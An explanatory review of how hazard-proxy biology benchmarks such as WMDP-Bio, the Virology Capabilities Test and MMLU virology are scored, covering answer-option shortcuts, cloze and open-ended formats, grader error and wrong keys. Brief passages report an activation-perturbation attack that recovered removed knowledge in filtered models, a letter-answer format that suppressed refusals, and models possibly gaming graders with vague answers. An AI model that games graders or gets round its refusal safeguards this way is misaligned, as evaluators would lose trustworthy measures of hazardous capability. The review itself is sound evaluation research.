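After the strongly filtered model also underwent circuit breaking, a kind of training that scrambles a model's internal activity when the input concerns a chosen topic, it scored exactly 25.00% on the robust questions, according to EleutherAI. This result doesn't establish that the model's earlier margin over chance came from knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models with circuit breaking also did poorly on biology questions when given a passage containing the answer. Such a model may also be unable to use cues in the options, so its score would fall to chance whether the margin had come from knowledge or from those cues.

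### High scores change less than low ones

Developers still report scores on the full benchmark. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of an open model for programming, used all 1,273 questions. Code World Model scored 78.1%, and the best of the three comparison models, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 86.4%.

Removing the 405 questions could not lower such scores very far. Even if a model with overall accuracy *a* got all 405 right, its accuracy on the robust set would be

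(1,273*a* − 405) / 868.

This gives 80% for Maverick and 68% for Code World Model, so both would remain far above chance under the least favourable assumption. The same calculation gives 18% for gemma-2b-it, which answered 560 questions correctly. That is below chance, so the 405 questions could account for its entire advantage over blind guessing.

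## Whether a right answer without the question shows a flaw or knowledge

Whether the 405 screened questions should count against a model depends on how models answer them correctly with the stem hidden. The options may leak the answer, in which case the test is flawed and the choices-only baseline measures the extent of the flaw. Or a capable model may infer the question from the options and then answer it from real knowledge, which is close to what the test was meant to measure. The baseline alone can't show which explanation is right. Most attempts to find out have used general-knowledge and common-sense tests, so their results may not fully apply to hazardous biology.

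### Where the method comes from

Hiding part of a test from a model is a practice that predates chatbots. In one standard task, a model must decide whether a second sentence follows from a first. In 2018 Adam Poliak and colleagues trained models on the second sentence alone to find out how much the sentence writers' habits revealed about the answer.

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) showed in *Artifacts or Abduction* that large language models can do something similar without special training. They gave four open models 5 to 25 examples containing only options and keys, then tested them on MMLU, ARC (school science) and HellaSwag. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model clearly beat a rule that always gives the most common answer letter, by up to 33 percentage points.

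They also tested whether memorisation was the cause by keeping the question but making all four options identical or blank, so that only a model that had memorised the right letter could do well. The models almost never beat the simple rule. They then had the models label each option on its own as true or false. A model scored 1/*k* if it labelled *k* options true, including the key, 0 if it labelled only wrong options true, and 0.25 if it labelled nothing true. On ARC and MMLU the models did worse this way than when they saw the options together, so they must have been comparing options. They could have done this by spotting the odd one out or by inferring what question would have these four answers.

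### Training a small model on the options

The evidence that the options give away the answer is strongest when a small model can learn to pick the correct one from the options alone. *Answer Matching* trained Qwen3-4B to do this and tested it on items it had not seen. Where a benchmark had no training set, the researchers trained the model on half of the test items and tested it on the other half.

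| Benchmark | Chance level | Accuracy without the question | Share of the possible gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |

The last column is (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance), which adjusts for the different numbers of options. Llama 3.3, which was not trained on the options, scores 40% on this measure when given only the answer choices from WMDP-Bio.

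GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag. Models prompted with only the options do less well on it than on HellaSwag, but the trained model did better. WMDP-Bio Robust could have the same weakness.

Some of the cues are crude. In one MMLU-Pro item on entropy, nine options end in a unit and the correct answer is 0 with no unit. The researchers also trained DeBERTa-v3-large, an older model with about half a billion parameters, and got similar accuracy on MMLU, HellaSwag and the two-option TruthfulQA. A model that small is unlikely to reconstruct the questions and answer them from deep knowledge.

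The form of the options can't be the whole explanation, though. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Does Question Really Matter?* that Qwen2-72B scored 48.8% on MMLU from the options alone, without training on them. That is about ten points more than the much smaller Qwen3-4B scored after such training. If only form mattered, Qwen3-4B should have had the advantage. Qwen2-72B was probably using knowledge or memorised material.

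Training a model on keyed options also blurs the distinction it is supposed to test, between item flaws and knowledge. Keys are mostly true statements, so a model trained on several hundred keyed options about viruses will learn some virology. On a narrow test like WMDP-Bio, part of the trained model's score could come from facts it learned from other items during training.

### The odd one out in TruthfulQA

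TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Its original multiple-choice version gave one correct answer and several wrong ones, many of which paraphrased each other. An invented item in the same style might offer "carrots let you see in the dark", "carrots give you night vision" and "carrots do not give you night vision". The first two make the same claim, so if only one option is correct, it must be the third.

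In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025), Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, worked with Mark Kurzeja on two rules for choosing an answer without seeing the question. On 256 of the TruthfulQA questions, always choosing the odd one out would score 73%, compared with 22.4% for blind guessing. Also eliminating any option that implies another would in theory raise the score to 79.6%. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 66.6% when it applied both rules without seeing the questions.

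Such a cue can exist without models using it. Owain Evans, James Chua and Stephanie Lin responded with a two-option version, described in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025), and argued that past scores were probably sound. Nearly all the models they tested scored higher with two options than with the full set, whereas a model that relied on picking the odd one out should have scored lower without the extra options.

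This rules out heavy use of the cue but not moderate use, because guessing scores 50% on the new version. Suppose a model applied the odd-one-out rule to half of the questions it couldn't answer and guessed on the other half. By Turner's figures, it would get about 48% right across both halves on the old version, slightly less than it would get by guessing on the new one.

The repair also left cues behind, as Qwen3-4B's 83% shows. *Judging by the Cover* had to discard 314 of the 790 pairs in the two-option version before the accuracy of a surface-feature check fell close to chance.

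### Pairs of questions with the same options

Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, asked whether models that can exploit the options do so when they can also read the question. They used a contrast set, in which two questions share the same options but have different keys. An invented pair:

> What do bees turn into honey? **Nectar**; pollen
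>
> What do bees carry between flowers that lets the plants set seed? Nectar; **pollen**

A model that ignores the question and always picks "nectar" gets one question right and the other wrong, so no cue in the options can raise its score above 50%.

Writing such pairs by hand is slow, so they searched for existing ones among 7,611 items from six common-sense datasets. They linked two items when the key to each meant nearly the same as a distractor in the other, then chose the largest set of links that used no item twice. This gave 820 questions.

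Twelve models ranked almost the same on the contrast set as on the original items. Kendall's tau, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.88 with five worked examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. This means that only three or four of the 66 pairs of models changed order. Balepur and Rudinger concluded that none of the models owed its rank mainly to shortcuts.

That is good evidence about rankings but much weaker evidence about the scores themselves. If shortcuts had raised every model's score by 15 points, the order would be the same. In a hazard-proxy test, the score itself matters more than the ranking, because a developer wants to know whether a model is near chance or past a threshold. A contrast set in biology would help, but mining one from WMDP-Bio looks unpromising. At the same yield, its 1,273 items would produce about 137 questions, and probably fewer, since long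 and heavily qualified keys seldom reappear as distractors elsewhere.

### Can models guess the question?

The second reading requires that models can recover a hidden question, and they often can. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur and colleagues had models write a question to fit the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this was about as accurate as answering from the options directly. Of the 43 answerable questions they examined that Llama 2 had written before picking the key, 42% had the same meaning as the real question. When the model picked a distractor, its question never matched the real one.

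Newer models do better when they see only the answer options. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models that can write out their reasoning before answering, on 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC from the options alone. Reasoning raised choices-only accuracy in only 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer raised it only slightly.

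The models' written reasoning was more informative than their scores. One researcher sorted 180 samples by strategy, and a second independently labelled 20 of them, with 93% agreement. In some samples, the model relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. In others, it recalled facts about the options, eliminated false ones, looked for what the options had in common or tried to guess the question. Shallow cues were more common when the model got the answer wrong. When models guessed a question and chose the correct option, the guess matched the real question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% when they chose a wrong one.

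These models may have reached the right answer by recovering the question, or they may have picked an answer first and then inferred a question to fit it. A model that picks an option for its length will infer a question closer to the real one if that option happens to be the key, because the key answers the real question. Written reasoning can also be a poor record of how a model reached its answer. These samples passed three standard checks, including one in which the researchers planted cues and looked for them in the reasoning, but Balepur and colleagues still treat them only as soft evidence.

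A third possibility is that the model has memorised the set of options. Cao and colleagues replaced each item's distractors with wrong options from other items, and Qwen2-72B's choices-only score on MMLU fell from 48.8% to 35.3%. They take this as a sign that models had seen the original combinations in training. But the swap would also stop a model from inferring the question from the options, since three of the four now come from other questions.

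Their training experiment is more direct. After they trained Llama 2 7B on items from 15 MMLU subjects, its choices-only accuracy rose from 30.8% to 63.1% on those subjects and from 27.7% to 36.5% on 15 subjects left out of the training. Memorisation can therefore produce very high choices-only accuracy, but the experiment doesn't establish how much of any existing model's choices-only accuracy comes from memorisation.

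### BenchMarker's inferred-question test

BenchMarker, from Balepur and colleagues, turns the distinction into a rule that software can apply to each item:

1. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet see the options without the stem. Each reasons step by step, picks an answer and then guesses the missing question.
2. A judge model compares the guessed question with the real one and decides whether they mean the same thing.
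3. The item has a shortcut if, by majority vote of the three models, they find the key but their inferred question does not match the real one.

To validate the judge, the researchers compared its verdicts with human labels on 271 items. GPT-5, the best of 23 candidates, agreed with the humans on 82%, whereas calling every item sound would have matched them on 64%. Cohen's kappa was 0.61, meaning that GPT-5 covered 61% of the distance from chance agreement, which works out to about 54%, to perfect agreement. Two human labellers agreed with each other on 84% of a sample of 50, which leaves little room for a judge to do better.

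These numbers concern only the second step. Like GPT-5, the human labellers compared guessed questions with real ones, so the validation shows that GPT-5 can detect whether two questions match. It doesn't show that a match means the model used knowledge, or that a mismatch means it used a cue.

TruthfulQA is some evidence that the gap matters. Its choices-only accuracy was 83%, but BenchMarker found shortcuts in only 6% of items. Turner, working by hand on the original version, had found that 219 of 256 questions (85.5%) were open to at least one of the two tricks. The results probably differ because many TruthfulQA options restate the question in full, so any model can recover the question, even one that chose its answer by looking for the odd one out.

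Balepur and colleagues ran ten models on complete items and found that average accuracy was 77% both on items with a reported shortcut and on the rest. This is evidence against the idea that the rule finds items where models gain easy marks. Models may ignore shortcuts when they can read the question. The rule may also tend to select items whose questions are hard to guess, and these may be harder to answer too.

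### One biology item, answered three ways

Here is an invented item:

> Why do many cacti open the pores in their skin at night?
>
> A. To let in moonlight
> B. To take in carbon dioxide while losing less water than they would by day
> C. To attract bats
> D. To cool their roots

A model that can't see the stem could pick B just because it is the longest option. It could also recall that plants take in carbon dioxide through pores that let water escape, realise that the question must be about opening them at night, and answer it. Or it could notice that B describes something plants really do, without working out what the question was.

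BenchMarker's rule could misjudge two of these. A model that chose B for its length could still easily write a question about plants opening their pores at night, because B almost contains that question, and the rule would then report no shortcut. The rule would report a shortcut if a model recognised B as sound biology but guessed that the question was about drought, even though the model had used knowledge. Asking for the question before the answer would make the first error less likely, though a model could still choose an option before it writes anything.

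Editing the item is a more direct test. If B read "To save water", its length would no longer give it away, and a model that still picked it would need some other reason. Balepur and colleagues tried this on an ARC item about reactions that give off heat, with a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle as the options. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine, which was the key, as the only option that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model switched to the glass bottle, so it had been sorting the objects by room. This was only one item, but the edit changed the suspected cue, which makes the result easier to interpret than a guessed question.

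### What each reading means for a hazard test

If the answer options give away the correct answer, a model can score well on a hazard-proxy test without having the knowledge. A developer might then restrict a harmless model, or conclude that unlearning had failed when it had worked. Rewriting or removing the items would fix this. But if models are answering from knowledge, removing the items discards good evidence. That is probably the worse mistake for a test meant to warn of danger, because the lower score on the remaining items could be falsely reassuring.

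A right answer without the question is also more likely to show relevant knowledge in a hazard test than in a school exam, because someone trying to cause harm has to tell workable ideas from unworkable ones. A model that can see that only one of four proposed mechanisms is plausible already has some of that knowledge, and may have it even if it can't guess the question. On this view, BenchMarker's rule is too strict for a hazard test because it counts that kind of recognition as a shortcut.

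This argument has limits, because an attacker doesn't start with four options and a guarantee that one of them is right. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, point out that choosing among answers and producing one are separate skills, and that models are inconsistent between them. The knowledge may also be too basic. School biology is enough to reject moonlight in the cactus item, and a similar level may be enough to reject weak distractors in a virology item whose stem asks for something far more specialised. A right answer without the stem can therefore reflect real knowledge but be poor evidence of the knowledge the test was built to detect.

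None of the 12 benchmarks that Balepur and colleagues audited is a hazard-proxy test, and a search found no one who had run the inferred-question test on WMDP-Bio. Running it would not be difficult, since O'Brien and colleagues have published labels for the 405 items. Some chat models might refuse to answer without a question, which is why Cao and colleagues left such models out of their experiments. Biologists would also need to check the judge's verdicts. If the judge disagreed with them as often as GPT-5 disagreed with BenchMarker's human labellers, it would misjudge about 73 of the 405 items.

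## Scoring the same knowledge without four fixed options

An evaluator can change the format so that the options provide fewer clues to the answer, instead of working out which items contain shortcuts. In cloze scoring, the model rates each option without seeing the others. An open-ended question has no options, and a grader compares the model's answer with a reference. A multiple-response item lists several statements, any number of which may be true, and the model scores only if it judges all of them correctly. All three formats make guessing less rewarding, but they introduce errors of their own.

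### How cloze scoring works

O'Brien and colleagues used cloze scoring alongside WMDP-Bio Robust, the 868 questions left after their options-only screen. They gave the model a question followed by one of its options, as if that option were the answer, and recorded how probable the model found the text. They did this for all four options and took the one with the highest length-normalised log-probability as the model's answer. For a question *q* and an option *a* made up of *n* tokens, the score is

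(1/*n*) × [log *p*(*a*₁ | *q*) + log *p*(*a*₂ | *q*, *a*₁) + … + log *p*(*a*ₙ | *q*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ₋₁)].

Without the division by *n*, long options would usually lose, because every extra token multiplies the option's probability by another number below 1. Suppose that, for the earlier question about which gas makes dough rise, a model gives "oxygen" a probability of 0.25, "carbon" 0.20, and "dioxide" 0.90 after "carbon". "Carbon dioxide" then has a probability of 0.18, so it would lose to "oxygen". With normalisation it wins, because its average log-probability per token is −0.86, compared with −1.39 for "oxygen".

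Dividing by length can favour wordy options, which in WMDP-Bio are often the correct ones. Long options tend to contain many words that are easy to predict whatever the question is, as "dioxide" is after "carbon" in the example. An evaluator could check for this bias by scoring the same options without the question.

### The 197 questions that need their options

Some questions make no sense in this format. O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to look for them, and it flagged 197 of the 1,273 questions (15.5%). The remaining 1,076 make up the set they called WMDP-Bio Verified Cloze.

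The instructions to o3 listed several reasons to exclude a question. One was that its options refer to each other, since "Both A and C" means nothing on its own. Another was that it asks for a choice from a particular list. For example, "Which of the following flours makes the chewiest loaf?" has no fixed answer unless the reader knows which flours are listed. A third was that the options merely complete the stem.

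Taken literally, the instructions would exclude every question that contains "which of the following", but many of those are easy to repair. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, reworded 394 of the biology questions to ask them without options, for example changing "Which of the following genes" to "What genes". That is twice as many questions as o3 excluded, so o3 probably kept many that had this wording but a clear answer.

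### Lower scores and a different order

All the models that O'Brien and colleagues tested scored lower on the cloze questions. The table shows four of them.

| Model | Multiple choice, all 1,273 | Multiple choice, 868 robust | Cloze, 1,076 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model | 52.79% | 43.20% | 36.34% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.04% | 52.42% | 36.15% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 69.60% | 61.41% | 49.81% |
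| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.43% | 64.63% | 46.28% |

The difference in questions between the columns explains only part of the drop. Even if Llama had answered all 197 excluded questions correctly in multiple choice, it would have got 725 of the other 1,076 right, or 67%. Its cloze score on those 1,076 questions was 21 points lower. For the unfiltered model, the same calculation gives a drop of at least 8 points.

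The drop should not all be attributed to shortcuts. A model that sees all four options can legitimately compare them and reject the ones it knows to be false. Cloze scoring also penalises a model that knows the fact but would have worded it differently. The change in the models' ranking suggests that wording matters. Gemma beat the unfiltered model by 8 to 9 points in multiple choice but not at all in cloze, where Tulu also overtook Llama. Cloze scoring seems to measure something rather different from multiple choice, not just the same knowledge without the guessing.

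### Filtered models at chance

The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained without hazardous biology scored at about chance level on the cloze questions. They scored well above chance in multiple choice, even on the robust set, where the strongly filtered model kept about half of the unfiltered model's margin over chance. If it had also kept half of the margin on the cloze questions, it would have scored about 30.7%. Random guessing on 1,076 questions gives a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so a score 5.7 points above the 25% chance level would have been easy to detect.

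The filters may have removed the knowledge, with shortcuts accounting for the remaining multiple-choice accuracy. But partial knowledge could produce the same pattern, because a model might know enough to pick the right answer from four options but not enough to assign the highest probability to its exact wording.

The test format also affects which safeguard looks better. Circuit breaking, which is training that scrambles a model's internal activity on a chosen topic, lowered multiple-choice scores slightly more than filtering did, but filtering did slightly better in cloze.

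### An attack that worked only in multiple choice

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to recover the missing knowledge by disturbing the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They searched for a single disturbance, applied at five layers, that would make a model answer 32 held-out questions correctly, and then applied it while the model answered the test questions. It was surprisingly effective against the filtered models in the multiple-choice format but failed in the cloze format.

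They speculate that the attack taught the models general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. This is plausible, since 32 questions can't supply the facts needed to answer hundreds of others, so the attack must have drawn on something the models already had. That could be skill at using the options or partial knowledge that the models weren't using. The comparison between formats is also imperfect, because the researchers fitted the attack to each format separately, and a disturbance that works may be harder to find in cloze. Running the attacked models on the options without the questions would help separate these explanations, since a general trick for using options should raise that score too.

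Another of their experiments suggests the same thing. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology papers to contain false information, expecting that training the filtered models on these papers would make them more ignorant. Scores often went up instead. They guess that text resembling biology made the models better at exploiting cues in the test. However, for one of the two versions, they told Claude to leave common-knowledge biology intact, so some of the improvement could have come from true statements that survived the rewriting.

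### Matching free answers to a reference

Open-ended questions test whether a model can produce an answer and not just recognise one, but they are harder to mark. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* proposes marking the answers with a second model. The model being tested answers without seeing any options, and the second model, which has the reference answer, decides whether the two answers mean the same thing in the context of the question.

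The researchers first tested this on hard problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark whose free-form answers can be checked by rule-based software. They scored one model, Qwen2.5-7B, in several ways and compared each set of scores with the software's results. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Scoring method | Agreement with the rule-based check (π) |
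|---|---|
| Answer matching by Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
| Judging by DeepSeek v3 without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Asking the model about each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |

A small model given the reference answer marked responses better than DeepSeek v3, which is several hundred times larger, did without it. When DeepSeek v3 also had the reference, its agreement rose to 0.98. In 85% of the multiple-choice disagreements, the model picked the right option but had failed to produce the answer by itself.

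Asking about each option separately gave an overall score of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the two methods often disagreed about which questions the model got right. A score can therefore be accurate on average but unreliable for individual questions, which matters if an evaluator wants to know which topics a model has mastered.

The cloze result is a reason for caution about filtered models that score at chance in that format, because cloze scores on these mathematics problems barely predicted what a model could produce when asked. Mathematics may be an unusually bad case, because models often need to write out their working, whereas many WMDP-Bio questions ask for a fact. Cloze scoring probably works better on those questions, but the mathematics result doesn't show how much better.

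For questions with answers in ordinary language, the researchers marked by hand 800 responses from each of two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Recent models acting as matchers agreed with the human markers about as well as the humans agreed with each other. Without the options, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell by over 20%, and the best model scored 60%.

Those results cover only questions that make sense without options and have a single correct answer. Restricting the benchmarks to such questions removed more than half of their items and shifted the mix towards science and engineering. If WMDP-Bio lost the same share, fewer than 637 of its questions would remain, compared with the 1,076 that o3 passed for cloze. Open questions face a stricter requirement because a free answer can be anything, whereas a cloze question only needs its key to be more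 probable than three particular distractors. "What do bakers add to dough?" works in cloze if the options are salt, sand, soap and sawdust. As an open question it has many good answers, and a matcher with "salt" as its reference answer would mark "flour" wrong.

### The grader's mistakes

In multiple choice, software can compare two letters without error. Once a model or a person marks the answers, their mistakes become part of the score. If a model truly answers a share *a* of the questions correctly, and the grader rejects a share *m* of correct answers and accepts a share *f* of wrong ones, the expected score is

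*a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*f*.

A model that knows nothing scores *f*, so the grader's leniency replaces the 25% chance level as the floor. Suppose *m* and *f* are both 5%. A model that knows 10% of the answers then scores 14%, and one that knows 90% scores 86%. Leniency is the more serious of the two errors for a test meant to show that a model lacks knowledge, though a 5% floor is much lower than 25%.

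Graders tend to be lenient when they have no reference answer. In the *Answer Matching* experiments, over 80% of the errors that leading models made as judges came from accepting wrong answers. A reference largely fixes this, but *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that graders relying on one give low scores to correct answers that the reference leaves out. Averaging the verdicts of several graders doesn't correct an error they all share.

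A wrong key is the extreme case of a bad reference answer. A model that knows the right answer loses the mark, just as it does in multiple choice. If none of the four options is correct, a model may still pick the keyed one by eliminating the others, but in an open-ended test it would have to make the same mistake as the question writer. Moving to open-ended questions removes giveaway options but leaves wrong keys in place. Models might also learn to game the grader, for example by giving a vague answer or several answers at once. *Answer Matching* did not test for this, and it suggests reporting multiple-choice scores alongside open-ended ones.

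### The same 61 questions in both formats

A biosecurity study from RAND, an American research organisation, allows a direct comparison of the formats. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) asked seven leading models to name suitable software for biological design tasks. The models worked as agents that could search and browse the web before answering. Thirty-two questions were about a function in isolation, and 29 described a scenario with some degree of risk. Each model answered every question three times in each format.

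The multiple-choice version listed 53 programs, and the model could submit only one, but any suitable program counted as correct. The open-ended version also accepted unlisted programs if the team's biologists, after reviewing the literature, judged them suitable and specific enough.

On the questions without a scenario, six of the seven models scored above 80% in multiple choice, and all seven did slightly worse in the open-ended version. Lee and colleagues describe the multiple-choice scores as "marginally higher" and give no figure for the gap. Scores on the scenario questions were lower overall, but again generally higher in multiple choice than in the open-ended version.

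Shortcuts may still matter in ordinary four-option tests despite this small gap. A blind guess from the 53 names succeeds less than 2% of the time if one program is suitable, and 9% of the time if five are. The list also contains only names, so a model can't spot the key by its length or careful qualifications. The open-ended marking accepted programs that weren't on the list, which would have narrowed the gap. And 32 questions are too few to measure a small difference, since a model's score of 80% has a standard error of about 7 points. All seven models moved in the same direction, but they answered the same questions, so their results aren't independent.

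### Refusals in the open-ended format

A model can also lose marks because it declines to answer. Epifantsev and colleagues asked two small open models the WMDP questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form, repeating each open-ended question eight or ten times. Llama 3.1 8B often refused the open-ended questions, while Qwen3 8B refused much less often. Both models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even for questions that Llama usually refused without options. Further tests suggested that the instruction to reply with a letter suppressed the refusals.

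If a model scores 70% in multiple choice and 55% in open-ended form, the 15-point gap could come from shortcuts, refusals or both. Some evaluators report accuracy with and without refusals. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this for World-Class Biology, a set of 96 open-ended questions marked by a jury of three models. Beam, an open model, scored 37.9% overall and 39.8% on the questions it didn't refuse.

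Leaving out refusals could make scores misleading if models mostly refused the questions they were most, or least, likely to get right. Epifantsev and colleagues found little sign of this, since their two models did about as well in multiple choice on questions they had refused in open-ended form as on the rest. Larger models may behave differently. In the RAND study, some refused even in multiple choice, or a content filter blocked them, perhaps because they could write and search before choosing a letter.

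### Judging every statement

A multiple-response item keeps the list but makes guessing much harder. Here is an invented one:

> Which of these statements about baker's yeast are true?
>
> A. It is a fungus.
> B. It needs light to grow.
> C. It can survive drying.
> D. It releases carbon dioxide.

The key is A, C and D, and only that exact set earns the mark. Someone who flips a coin for each of *n* statements has a 1/2ⁿ chance of getting them all right.

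The biosecurity organisation SecureBio produces the best-known hazard-proxy test of this kind, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks about practical problems in virology laboratories. Ho and Berg (2025) report in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that it has single-answer, multiple-response and open-ended versions. SecureBio recommends the multiple-response version, which is also the hardest for models. The July 2026 release has 279 questions, of which 107 need no images. Reflection AI used those 107, each with four to ten statements, and gave no partial credit.

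The table shows how the number of statements affects the score, assuming that mistakes on different statements are independent.

| Statements | Coin-flip guessing | Test-taker right on 60% of statements | Test-taker right on 90% | Items with every statement keyed correctly, if 98% of statements are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 13% | 66% | 92% |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 1.7% | 43% | 85% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.6% | 35% | 82% |

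The 60% column is a rough model of test-wiseness. Test-takers can still use cues such as length and words like "always" to tell true statements from false ones, but someone with only a small advantage on each statement will rarely get eight right in a row, so this format is good at blocking shortcuts.

All-or-nothing scoring also magnifies differences in knowledge. Virology experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions, and Beam scored 52%. If every item had eight statements, the experts would need to judge about 82% of individual statements correctly to get that score, and Beam about 92%. The gap is real, but it looks much larger when one mistake makes the whole item wrong. Test-takers can also know a good deal and still score low on such a test, so a low score is less reassuring than it seems.

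Reflection AI's prompt also used a placeholder beginning with a dollar sign to show where the answer letters should go, and some models copied the dollar sign. The software treated these clear answers as missing until the team changed it to ignore the symbol. The scores still count refusals as wrong, so they may somewhat understate what the models know.

### More statements, more wrong keys

Strict scoring also compounds errors in the answer key. If question writers key 98% of statements correctly, an ordinary item with a single key has a 98% chance of being keyed correctly, but an item with eight statements has only a 0.98⁸, or 85%, chance of having them all keyed correctly. A perfect test-taker would lose the mark on the other 15% of items, and one who judges 90% of statements correctly would score about 37%, compared with 43% under a perfect key.

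The 85% figure is calculated as if errors fell at random. They probably cluster, because a writer who misunderstands an experiment may get several statements about it wrong. Clustering would raise the share of sound items above 85%. The share could range from 84%, if no two errors fell in the same item, to 98%, if all the errors fell in as few items as possible.

Ambiguity also does more damage in this format. In an ordinary item, a distractor only has to be worse than the key. "Sugar makes dough rise faster" is true of a small amount of sugar and false of a large one, but it is harmless as a distractor if another option is clearly better. In a multiple-response item, the writer has to classify it as true or false, and an expert who was thinking of the other amount loses the whole mark. Ho and Berg note that some VCT questions are so specialised that they approach the limits of expert agreement,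 so ambiguity may be a serious problem for a test of this kind.

High scores limit how many answer keys can be wrong. When the best model scored 43.8% in 2025, Ho and Berg argued that half of the questions could not plausibly have wrong keys, given the review process and the error rates typical of benchmarks. In Reflection AI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 56.4% on the text-only questions of the newer release. A model will rarely reproduce a wrong set of answers exactly unless it shares the writer's misconception or has memorised the key, so probably no more than about 44% of those questions have wrong keys. That is a very loose upper limit, and experts would have to rework the questions one by one to find the actual rate.

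## Wrong answer keys in the MMLU virology questions

Researchers have already checked one virology test item by item, though it is far more basic than the VCT. MMLU, the general-knowledge test used in several experiments above, has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, including 166 in virology. Students collected the questions from textbooks and free online sources. The virology questions were not written as a hazard-proxy test, and not all of them are about viruses. In the Stanford NLP copy, one is about who benefits most from Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Hazard researchers use the virology set mainly to check whether a model that has lost dangerous knowledge still has related harmless knowledge.

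Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, examined 100 randomly chosen MMLU virology questions and found errors in 57. No other audit has found so many wrong answer keys in a subject so closely related to tests of hazardous knowledge.

### Four checks in a fixed order

The audit began with 100 items from each of 30 subjects. The version that Gema and colleagues published at a conference in April 2025 covers all 57 subjects, and they call the resulting set of 5,700 labelled items MMLU-Redux. For each item, an annotator asked:

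1. Is the question clear, and does it give enough information to answer?
2. Are the options clear and distinct?
3. Is exactly one option correct?
4. Does the key match that option?

The annotators also looked for each item's original source and, when they found it, compared the item with it. Each item received only one label, for the first check it failed.

| Verdict | Virology items out of 100 |
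|---|---|
| Sound | 43 |
| Wrong key | 33 |
| Unclear question | 14 |
| More than one correct answer | 4 |
| No correct answer | 4 |
| Unclear options | 2 |

One passage of the paper gives the share of wrong keys as 30%, but the appendix lists 33, and the categories add up to 57 only with 33. That figure excludes the 4 items with no correct answer, whose keys are also wrong. Including them brings the total to 37. The count may also miss vague questions with wrong keys, because these would have been classed only as vague.

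Because the sample covers most of the 166 items, sampling error is small, and the error rate for the full set is probably between 51% and 63%. Disagreement about what counts as an error adds more uncertainty. The annotators' agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.67, which would mean the same sound-or-flawed verdict on about 84% of items in a set where 57% are flawed. The annotators, whom the paper calls experts, were its own authors, and they acknowledge that covering MMLU's subjects properly would probably take a wider range of specialists. The wrong keys are probably the most reliable part of the count, because an annotator can check a key against the textbook's answer, whereas the clarity of a question is a matter of judgement.

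### Mostly a problem of two subjects

Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of questions across MMLU contain an error. In 2023 the YouTube channel AI Explained had already reported missing context and wrong answers in a video, and a commenter on *Broken Benchmark MMLU*, a forum post about the video, guessed that 1–2% of the labels were wrong. That guess was fairly close for wrong keys alone, which the annotators found in 84 of 3,000 items (2.8%) in the first 30 subjects.

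But 54 of those 84 were in virology and college chemistry, subjects a researcher might choose for work on biological and chemical weapons. In samples of the same size from other subjects close to virology, the annotators found far fewer flawed items, with five in high school biology, two in college biology and none in medical genetics. The error rate seems to depend more on where the questions came from and how they were copied than on the field.

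### Copying an answer list

Most of the virology items came from the student resources of the textbook *Human Virology*. Gema and colleagues suspect that the errors arose when someone extracted the questions and answers, because many of the wrong keys belong to easy questions. A virologist is unlikely to have made the mistakes in the following two examples. One question asks for the name of an outbreak in which a new virus suddenly spreads around the world, and the key is not "pandemic". Another asks how best to prevent future Ebola outbreaks. The textbook's quiz gives rebuilding health services and training staff as the answer, but MMLU's key is to send in American and European army teams.

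One possible cause is a shift in the answer list, though the audit does not establish exactly what went wrong. For example, if the answers to a quiz run B, D, A, A, C and a script misses the first one, question 1 gets D, question 2 gets A, question 3 still gets the correct answer, A, by chance, and question 4 gets C. If such a fault had assigned keys roughly at random, about a quarter would still be right, so 33 wrong keys would imply about 44 affected items. A shift would also produce runs of wrong keys when the questions are in the textbook's order, which anyone with the original quiz could check.

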